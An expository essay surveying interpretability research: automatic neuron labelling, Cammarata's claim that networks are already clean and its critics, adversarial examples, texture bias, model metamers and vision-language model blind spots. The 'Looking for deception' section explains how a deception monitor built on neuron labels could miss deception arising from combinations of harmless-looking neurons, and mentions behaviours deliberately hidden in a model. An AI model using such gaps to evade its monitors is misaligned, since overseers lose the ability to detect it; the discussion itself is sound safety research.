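The usual procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who tried to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL at OpenAI. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, they showed GPT-4 the passages where a neuron was most active, with its activation at each word, and asked for a short description. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and had it guess the neuron's activation at every word of some test passages. A label's score is the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

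$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2\,\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron's real activations at "the", "editor", "folded" and "newspaper" are 0, 2, 0 and 10. The second model uses the label "the newspaper business" and predicts 0, 8, 0 and 10. The score is 0.83, which looks good even though the neuron barely responds to "editor".

Automatic labels can match the ones people write. On one automatic quality score, labels for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.61 and people's own descriptions averaged 0.55. But two reasonable labels for the same unit may lead to different predictions. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists two labels for one SAE feature in GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 described it as phrases about moral or ethical concepts, particularly righteousness and wickedness, and GPT-4o-mini as terms for moral righteousness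 and wickedness. Only the first label suggests that the feature might also respond to "informed consent". Both labels fit the obvious examples, so someone would have to test phrases like this one to tell which label is more accurate.

A sensible label also doesn't show that the network learned anything, since the SAEs trained on random networks produced features with sensible labels too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes and other common methods have the same problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

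### Labels from two million classes

Concept induction instead takes its labels from an ontology, a formal hierarchy of classes. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used an ontology of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron in an image network, they collected a group of pictures that activated it strongly and a group that hardly activated it. People had already listed the objects in these pictures, and the researchers matched those objects to classes in the ontology. A reasoning program then searched for a combination of classes that covered the first group and excluded the second. To test the label, the researchers gathered new pictures of what it named and checked whether the neuron responded.

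A label produced this way has a place in the hierarchy, so a program can draw further conclusions from it. From the label "oven", for instance, it can derive that the neuron responds to a kind of kitchen appliance. A phrase written by GPT-4 isn't defined by a hierarchy in this way. But because the search starts from lists of objects, it can only find classes that those objects share. No matter how many classes it had to choose from, it would struggle with the neuron that network dissection labeled "airplane" but that actually responded to shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

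### What the strongest examples can't show

Both methods use the inputs that activate a unit, but some units respond to something being missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can easily form such a neuron, for example by adding the amount of long red fur in a picture and subtracting the amount of spaniel snout. This neuron might score 1 for an Irish setter and 0 for a spaniel with the same fur. The pictures that activate it most all show red fur, so a labeller would probably call it a red fur neuron and miss that a spaniel snout lowers its activation.

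To see whether real networks do this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each neuron or channel near the end of three image networks, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 before the edit, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen from the images that activated the unit least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer. Some channels in ResNet-50 responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed.

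The suppression can matter a lot in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colourful patch. A common remedy trains the network to ignore the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. When the researchers moved the patches to the malignant cases, the network recognised only 17% of those cases, apparently because it still used a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Training it to ignore the absence as well raised that figure to 43%. On pictures with no patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

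None of this is hard to express in symbols. "Red fur and no spaniel snout" takes one conjunction and one negation. A labeller just has to look at what lowers a neuron's activity as well as what raises it.

Labels can also miss how a neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John". It activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little in common, and the automatic label, which describes only when the neuron activates, doesn't include the name John. Someone who looks at the output can describe this effect in one word.

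### The cat, the car and the V

The best-known example of a neuron with no single description is in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had also made that case, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

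Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate the neuron and decided that they share a V shape. This explains other responses too. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that round shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. A description that covers new cases, including when the neuron doesn't fire, is better than a list of two objects. The V shape may still be an incomplete description. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common. Comparing the neuron's response to a cat's face with its response to a plain V of the same size and angle would help show how much the cat itself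 adds.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the improved version's last layer easy to interpret. When he trained copies across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will have neurons that each respond to unrelated things.

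He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

This account of how such neurons develop is plausible, but a person can connect almost any two things given enough steps, so finding a link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is weak evidence for it. The order in which the meanings appear is better evidence. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the account would be wrong for that neuron. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop.

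### Ninety per cent of what?

The figure that attracted the most attention came from Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in that model can be strongly negative or positive, so he treats each side, or pole, as a separate unit. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

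How broad a neuron looks depends on how strongly it must respond before the response counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks broader if those responses count. Apparent breadth also depends on what a reader treats as one thing, such as the same idiom in two languages. Cammarata makes these points himself and doesn't want anyone to rely on a single score.

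He contrasts the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that the 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret. The two figures aren't comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in his newsletter, thezvi. The 1.7% covers neurons in GPT-2 XL whose label scored above 0.7, meaning that guesses based on the label accounted for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity. The 90% covers poles judged to have one main job, based on how closely related their uses are. A neuron could easily have one clear job and still score below 0.7, if nobody can say how strongly it will respond to each word. Splitting neurons into poles also makes them look simpler, because a neuron that is positive for V shapes and negative for round ones counts as two poles with one job each.

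Cammarata later went back to the same model, GPT-2 XL, with modern AI tools and found that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. Because the model was the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he found the definition of a single meaning too loose and thought several of the essay's examples still looked like neurons with several meanings. He also doubts that studying single neurons can guarantee a complete picture. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects might look harmless by itself but be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The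 example is deliberately silly, but checking combinations is a real problem, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons and many more groups of three.

Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because people can know what most neurons do without understanding how they work together.

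Goodfire is a business, valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and it benefits if people believe that networks are understandable. This makes outside checks more valuable, particularly where the result depends on someone's judgement of what counts as one job, though it doesn't make the claim false.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, replaced some of that judgement with measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

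That test is easy, because anyone told that a neuron responds to newspapers can pick out passages about newspapers from random text, even if the neuron responds only to their front pages. In a harder test, the second model guessed the neuron's strong activations word by word, and the researchers put its guesses in place of the real ones. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that the researchers could have restored. That is much better than one would expect from the labels of 2023, though the descriptions are still approximate. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

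Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a programme run by Anthropic, give some support from outside Goodfire. They looked at what neurons add to the model's vectors and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out neurons that add unrelated concepts in different cases.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already questioned whether researchers need learned dictionaries to find small sets of units that matter. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" and not "has". They ranked the model's units by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top few, and set all the others to their average values. Their measure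 of success was

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the chosen units left alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all of them averaged. If the preference is 4.0 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with the chosen units, the faithfulness is 0.95.

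Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than SAE features partly because they measured the MLP's output, after the neurons had been mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

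Neurons are the network's own parts, so using them avoids the reconstruction error that a learned dictionary introduces. But choosing a verb is a simple task, and people can't necessarily name what a small set of neurons represents. Arora and colleagues did find some easily interpreted neurons in a second task, which asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

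### Sentences instead of nouns

Some of Cammarata's best examples have no short name. One neuron tracks the sense of righteousness someone feels when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for a feeling or social cue like this are among the most common his team has found. When he gets stuck on a neuron, it often helps him to describe it without groups of nouns. This seems to have helped with InceptionV1, where he counts more than a hundred neurons for a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

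Two million classes are unlikely to include self-righteous bargain hunting, and a list ten times as long would probably miss it too. But English describes it in about twenty words, and a symbolic language with relations can come close:

$$\text{Righteous}(s) \land \exists p\,\exists q\,\big(\text{bought}(s,p) \land \text{cheaper}(p,q) \land \text{worksBetter}(p,q)\big)$$

The formula picks out a speaker $s$ who feels righteous and who bought something that is cheaper and works better than an alternative. It leaves out that the bargain is the reason for the feeling, which would need another relation, and it can't express how strongly the neuron responds to a slightly smug product review. Still, the parts of the combination are ordinary concepts, and the problem for a fixed list is that it doesn't include the combination.

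If labellers may use only a noun or a short phrase, they can fail to label a neuron that has a good description, because the inputs it responds to seem unrelated. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr" and also to apparent gibberish from web addresses. When decoded, the gibberish became words containing "pr".

### Coining a word

Some distinctions may take too long to spell out every time, even if a sentence can describe them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for them. The new words could stand for concepts that people want to teach a model, or concepts that a model has and people lack.

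To show that a model can learn such a word, they added a new token with its own vector to the model's vocabulary, then trained only that vector on examples of the intended behaviour. One word made answers longer and another made them more varied. In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what its new words meant, then put each definition into a prompt in place of the word. If the definition produced the same behaviour, it had captured at least part of the word's meaning. Some definitions worked because they contained words that seemed unrelated to the concept but had a similar effect on the model.

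These experiments show that a new word can steer a model, but not that people can learn the concept behind it. A word that only the model can apply correctly is a bit like saying "that shade" over the telephone to someone who can't see the color. To share a machine's concept, people need examples and a way to check that they have learned it.

Chess offers such a check. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the activations $h^+$ along lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with the activations $h^-$ along worse alternatives, and searched for a direction $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

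$$v \cdot h^+ \ge v \cdot h^-$$

The researchers kept a direction only if training on positions chosen with it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. To test for novelty, they also required the direction to be easier to rebuild from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, and attempted new positions for the same concepts. All four improved, having learned from examples without a word or definition for the concepts. The sample is very small, and studying any hard positions might have helped them a little. Even so, this is the best evidence that experts can learn a distinction that is new to them. The researchers could describe some of the positions afterwards in ordinary chess terms, such as giving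 up material for a long-term advantage, but a phrase like that also covers thousands of positions where the sacrifice would be a mistake.

### What a model is ready to say

Another way to look for words is to ask which ones an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalizable representations introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for this purpose. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each entry of a later vector changes when someone slightly changes each entry of an earlier one. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives a matrix $\bar J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens turns an activation $h_\ell$ into a score for every word:

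$$\text{word scores} = W\,\bar J_\ell\, h_\ell$$

where $W$ is the model's own last step from vectors to words. The lens can pick up a word that the model never writes, such as the state it has to identify on the way from a city to a capital.

Some positions add noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations, computed a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. Their version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary.

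A list of likely words still gives little detail. A reader who sees "John" can't tell whether the model is representing a Gospel or a password. The words also cover only a small part of the activations, although swapping that part alone had an outsized effect in the tests by Gurnee and colleagues. The rest may include grammar, position in the text and steps the model uses but isn't ready to report. People might well be able to describe some of it, but they can't get the words from the lens.

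Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use whole sentences to describe activation vectors. One model writes a description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with English text in place of the sparse features, so the reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how much the description leaves out.

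Describing a network's vector in words almost certainly loses some information. A 200-token description, at about 17 bits per token, can hold at most about 3,400 bits, and ordinary English holds far less. A vector of 4,096 16-bit entries takes up 65,536 bits. Much of the vector may not affect what the model does next, so the loss could be harmless, but checking this requires running the model on a vector rebuilt from the description.

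A good match can also mislead, much as leakage did in concept bottlenecks. The two models could come to use the choice between "big" and "large" as a code for something unrelated to size. Rewording the description without changing its meaning would expose such a code, because the match should get worse. Even without a code, the description may accurately report information in the vector that the rest of the network doesn't use.

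### Looking for deception

A unit or direction labelled "deception" may respond to stories about fraud, to the model's own false statements, or to both, and a high score on a set of mostly fictional examples wouldn't distinguish these possibilities. This matters in practice because the obvious way to detect when a model is deceiving someone is to monitor that unit or direction.

Cammarata thinks "deception" is a useful starting point, but the parts behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that nobody will know until they look. One neuron might be for flattering a customer and another for leaving out an awkward fact. In the most speculative part of his argument, he expects it to be easier to map the whole network and then find the relevant parts than to extract one broad concept from a network full of unlabelled neurons.

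Nanda's point about combinations is a serious difficulty. Suppose one neuron is active when the model computes that a share price will fall, and another when it advises a customer to buy. Both neurons have accurate, harmless labels. The advice is deceptive when both are active, and a monitor that checks each label separately will miss the deception. The toy version of irony had the same problem, because no single entry of the vector was ironic. A list of labels helps only if the monitor also has rules for combining them, and somebody has to know which rules to write.

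*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, in tests on harmful text, neurons chosen for their descriptions and outputs generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore the better way to detect a harm that people already have examples of. The neurons were more useful when there were no examples to train on, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

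## Are networks sensitive to the details that matter?

Networks sometimes respond to details that should make no difference, and a label can accurately describe a neuron that does this. For example, a classifier may call a dog a cat after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Networks also sometimes ignore details that change the right answer. A chatbot that accepts pictures may not notice which way a dog is facing.

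Both failures count against the idea that more detail by itself makes a representation more adequate. But networks often fail even when they have the information they need. In several cases researchers have traced, the activations contain the right detail in an easily readable form, and the network answers without using it.

### Patterns nobody can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. Tiny changes can work because they add up. A picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Changing one number by 0.01 moves the total by 0.001, but changing all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that increases the total, raises it by about 3.

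Researchers had tended to treat these errors as quirks of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes exploit real patterns. Suppose there are two classes, with $y = 1$ for one and $y = -1$ for the other, and a feature gives each picture $x$ a score $f(x)$ that averages zero. A feature is useful but not robust if

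$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and $\delta$ is any permitted small change. The score helps to predict the class of ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training picture. They altered the picture imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to the new class, then changed the label to match. To a person, the result looked like, for example, a dog labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

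If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have got about 10% right by guessing. When the researchers picked the new classes at random, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, they changed each class to another by a fixed rule, for example labeling every altered dog image as a cat. A network that learned from what people can see would call every unaltered dog a cat, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

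The harder version, which uses a fixed rule, is more convincing because anything visible points to the wrong answer. With random classes, a little visible information about the new class could leak into the altered pictures, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind.

So these patterns are present, readable and used, and they help to classify new photographs, but people can't name them, which is good evidence that networks learn distinctions outside human vocabulary. People may still be able to perceive them to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. Such features also don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran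 built some that don't rely on them, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on overlapping features.

Whether the patterns should matter depends on the task. Someone who only wants to sort more photographs from the same source has no reason to ignore them, but someone who expects attackers has a reason to. A list of attributes such as "has a tail" would resist these attacks if people filled it in, but if a network does, an attacker can alter the picture to change the attribute scores.

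### A cat with elephant skin

Texture is a visible detail that networks can rely on too much. The standard test, by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly classify these pictures by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 classify them by texture in 70% to 80% of trials.

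Researchers summarise the results with a score:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of pictures that the network classifies by shape and by texture. If it classifies 150 of 1,000 pictures by shape and 450 by texture, its shape bias is 0.25. The other 400 answers, which match neither, don't count. So a network that got three shapes and one texture right, and everything else wrong, would still score 0.75.

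The test pictures have problems too. *Visual Anagrams* describes a version of the test that keeps the misleading texture inside the object but removes it from the background. This change alone raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as special training against texture had on the original test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the borrowed "textures" can include outlines from the pictures they came from, so an answer counted as texture may depend on shape.

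*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders (networks that turn pictures into vectors) still mostly followed texture on a test of this kind, but shifted markedly towards shape when language was used to guide their training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human vision develops. The preference for texture therefore seems to depend on how a network is trained, rather than being a fixed property of large vision models or of vectors.

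The test measures only which information a network uses to answer, so a network that answers "elephant" may still have a perfectly readable record of the cat's outline. A list of body parts would do better on this picture, but texture is usually good evidence of what an animal is, and without it, leopards and cheetahs would be hard to tell apart.

### When noise counts as a picture

Finding out what a network ignores is harder, because there are so many possible details to check. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't require choosing the details in advance. In human colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A model metamer is an input that produces almost the same activations as another input at some stage of a network.

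To make one, the researchers record the activations $h(x)$ that a photograph produces at one stage. They start with random noise $x'$ and adjust its pixels, leaving the network alone, to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

Feather and colleagues accepted the result only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than two random pictures' activations match each other, and if the network put the result and the photograph in the same class. Each stage computes its activations from the previous stage's, so two pictures that match at one stage also match at every later stage.

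Participants then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, metamers from early stages were recognisable, but those from the last stages looked like noise to many people, who did little better than chance. The networks recognised these late-stage metamers as easily as the original photographs. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same pattern, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

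Networks that learned from pictures without labels also had unrecognisable metamers, so labels weren't the cause. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, made no difference to how well people recognised the metamers, so texture bias wasn't the cause either.

Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels, made metamers considerably easier for people to recognise. Training on random alterations of the same size helped less. Even after adversarial training, people couldn't reliably recognise metamers from late stages. Among 25 networks trained this way, resistance to attack didn't significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were. Evidently, a network can learn to ignore adversarial changes and still miss differences it should notice.

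Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that much of what each network ignores is specific to that network, and not something the task requires it to ignore.

In this case, the network does lose the detail. Its early stages distinguish the photograph from the noise, but its late stages barely do. The matches are only approximate, so a perfect decoder might still find some difference. Networks rarely see such pictures unless somebody makes them, and ordinary training gives a network little reason to reject them. A person with a list would reject them at once because noise has no legs, wheels or handles, but a network with the same list might not, judging by the bird classifiers that filled in attributes without looking at the right parts.

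### Which way is the dog facing?

Networks can also represent ordinary photographs too similarly. CLIP is a vision encoder trained on pictures and their captions, and many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use it or a similar encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are visibly different pictures with nearly the same CLIP embedding. The two pictures had to have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures alone.

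The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. They asked about both pictures in each of 150 pairs and gave credit only if a model got both right. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Guessing would earn credit for 25% of the pairs, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored lower. A model can easily score below chance on this test, because if it can't tell the pictures apart and so gives the same answer for both, it never gets a pair right.

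Tong and colleagues sorted the missed details into nine types, including direction, number, viewpoint and written text. Larger versions of CLIP, and versions trained on more data, clearly improved on only two: colour and appearance, and the state something is in. Two vision-language models that used CLIP did badly on much the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

A short list would include these details. Anyone who writes down "direction: left" has to decide which way the dog faces, but CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions, which rarely mention the direction.

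Models have improved since then. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks on which models tend to fail, divided into three broad groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60% on these groups, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%. The largest Qwen3.5 model, which anyone can download, scored 53%, 67% and 70%.

High scores can also come from memory. A model may answer that the two lines in a famous illusion are equal because its training data described the illusion, and give the same answer after someone makes one line longer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models kept the same answer when a change to the picture should have reversed it.

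### Lost between the picture and the answer

A cosine similarity of 0.95 doesn't show that CLIP has lost the detail, since the small difference between the two embeddings might still encode which way the dog faces. To find where a detail is lost, researchers have to compare what they can read from the encoder with the whole model's answers.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, did this with models made of three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called a projector that converts its vectors into a form the language model can take in, and the language model itself. In one kind of question, a picture has a marked point, and the model has to say which of four points in a second picture corresponds to it. To read the answer from the encoder, the researchers simply compared the vectors at those points and chose the most similar. This needs no training, so the decoder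 can't have learned the task by itself. (Depth did need a trained decoder.)

The table gives results for models with the DINOv2 encoder. In the last column, the model answered the same questions with a blank picture.

| Task | Read from the encoder | Model's answer | Answer with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
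| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching parts by their use | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On most of these tasks, the picture made little difference to the models' performance or even made it worse. Fu and colleagues found that the models were biased towards certain answer letters, and that the bias was much the same with a blank picture.

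The information was still present well past the encoder. The same comparisons worked on vectors from the projector and most layers of the language model, though on some tasks they became much less accurate in the last layer. Training up to ten extra vectors to add to the prompt improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers then trained each part of the model separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped most.

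These results show that the detail was present and readable, but that the language model mostly failed to use it. Liu et al. (2026) give further evidence in *Seeing but Not Believing*. They used masking to highlight the parts of a picture that a model's deeper layers already attended to, which improved accuracy in four model families without any training.

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced how much context the image vectors took in from each other, and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. So the language model isn't always the weak point, and can do some visual processing of its own, at least for the objects and parts they tested.

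### Squiggles need names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *VLMs Need Words* that a language model ignores visual detail it has because it relies on names. They divided the matching questions by whether the marked part had a common name. For example, a bicycle's pedal has one, but the joint between its head tube and top tube doesn't.

For named parts, Qwen3-VL 8B, a model from 2025, answered 65.3% correctly when it could reason in writing, close to the 68.6% that the researchers could read from its vectors. For parts without names, it answered 47.9% correctly and they could read 61.6%. (They used whichever layer gave the best result, which flatters the readings a little.)

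The contrast was stronger with drawings. The same model matched common shapes such as stars almost perfectly, but it got only 57.1% right with random squiggles, even though its vectors contained enough information to get 86.1% right. Asking it to reason in writing lowered that score to 37.7%, apparently because it invented misleading descriptions.

Shahgir and colleagues then taught the smallest Qwen3-VL model a made-up name for each squiggle. The training used single pictures, so it didn't teach the model to compare shapes across two. The model's score on matching rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with meaningless strings, 70.2% with people's names and 86.0% with ordinary words such as "cup". Its reasoning now identified both the marked shape and shape D as a brick, which gave D as the answer. All three kinds of name also helped a Gemma 3 model, but meaningless strings helped it most, so it isn't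 clear what makes a good name.

Being able to name a distinction made these models much more likely to use it. A fixed list of names can therefore improve a network that already has the visual detail, if the list covers the shapes in question. A list containing only "star" and "circle" wouldn't help with squiggles.

But the names aren't necessary. When the researchers trained the small Qwen model directly on matching squiggles, it got 98.7% right on new squiggles of the same complexity. It also got over 99% right on simple mazes, which weren't in this training, but only 62.8% on the most complex ones. It had no names for the mazes, so it must have learned to compare shapes more directly. The original failure probably reflects what its earlier training rewarded rather than a limit on what the network can do with unnamed detail.

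### Layout and "not"

Language models have both kinds of failure with text. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's layout, such as the spacing and punctuation between its parts, changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some tasks. Newer models can be much steadier, as they were in the dictionary tests with shuffled senses.

Sensitivity to layout isn't always a mistake. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied how Claude models process SVG, a text format that describes a picture one shape at a time. They found an SAE feature that responds to eyes in prose and also to the lines of code that draw eyes in a face. The feature stopped responding when they moved those lines above the line for the face. That is arguably correct, because SVG draws later shapes on top of earlier ones, so a filled face would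 then cover the eyes.

In code for a drawing of a dog, features for the nose appeared only when the line for the nose came after the lines for the eyes. If the shapes don't overlap, that order makes no difference to the picture. But the model reads the code from top to bottom, and a circle with no eyes before it could be anything. The model may recognise the nose further down, just as a model that has read only "The large pen" needs more text to tell whether the pen is for writing or for pigs. The missing feature shows that the distinction can't be read from the model at that line, not that the model never makes it.

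Networks can also fail in the opposite way with negation, when a small change should reverse the answer but doesn't. In 2020 Allyson Ettinger gave BERT short statements to complete, and "bird" was among its top guesses for both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". By 2025 there was also growing evidence that vision-language models had trouble with simple negations. Their training may be partly responsible, because a network can usually match pictures with captions by looking for the things a caption mentions, and few captions mention what isn't there. The network may then treat "A street with no cars" as a caption about cars.

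The word "not" is unlikely to vanish from the activations, and a probe could probably detect it easily. The network again fails to use information it has, and training can correct this, so results from BERT are weak evidence about the latest models.

Symbolic systems handle this case much better. A record with the entry "cars: no" can't be mistaken for one with "cars: yes", and in a logical language, putting ¬ in front of a statement always reverses its truth value. Changing the spacing has no effect. But something still has to translate the English sentence or the photograph into that notation, and if a network does the translating, it can miss the "not" in that step.

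## Do networks draw the distinctions that people draw?

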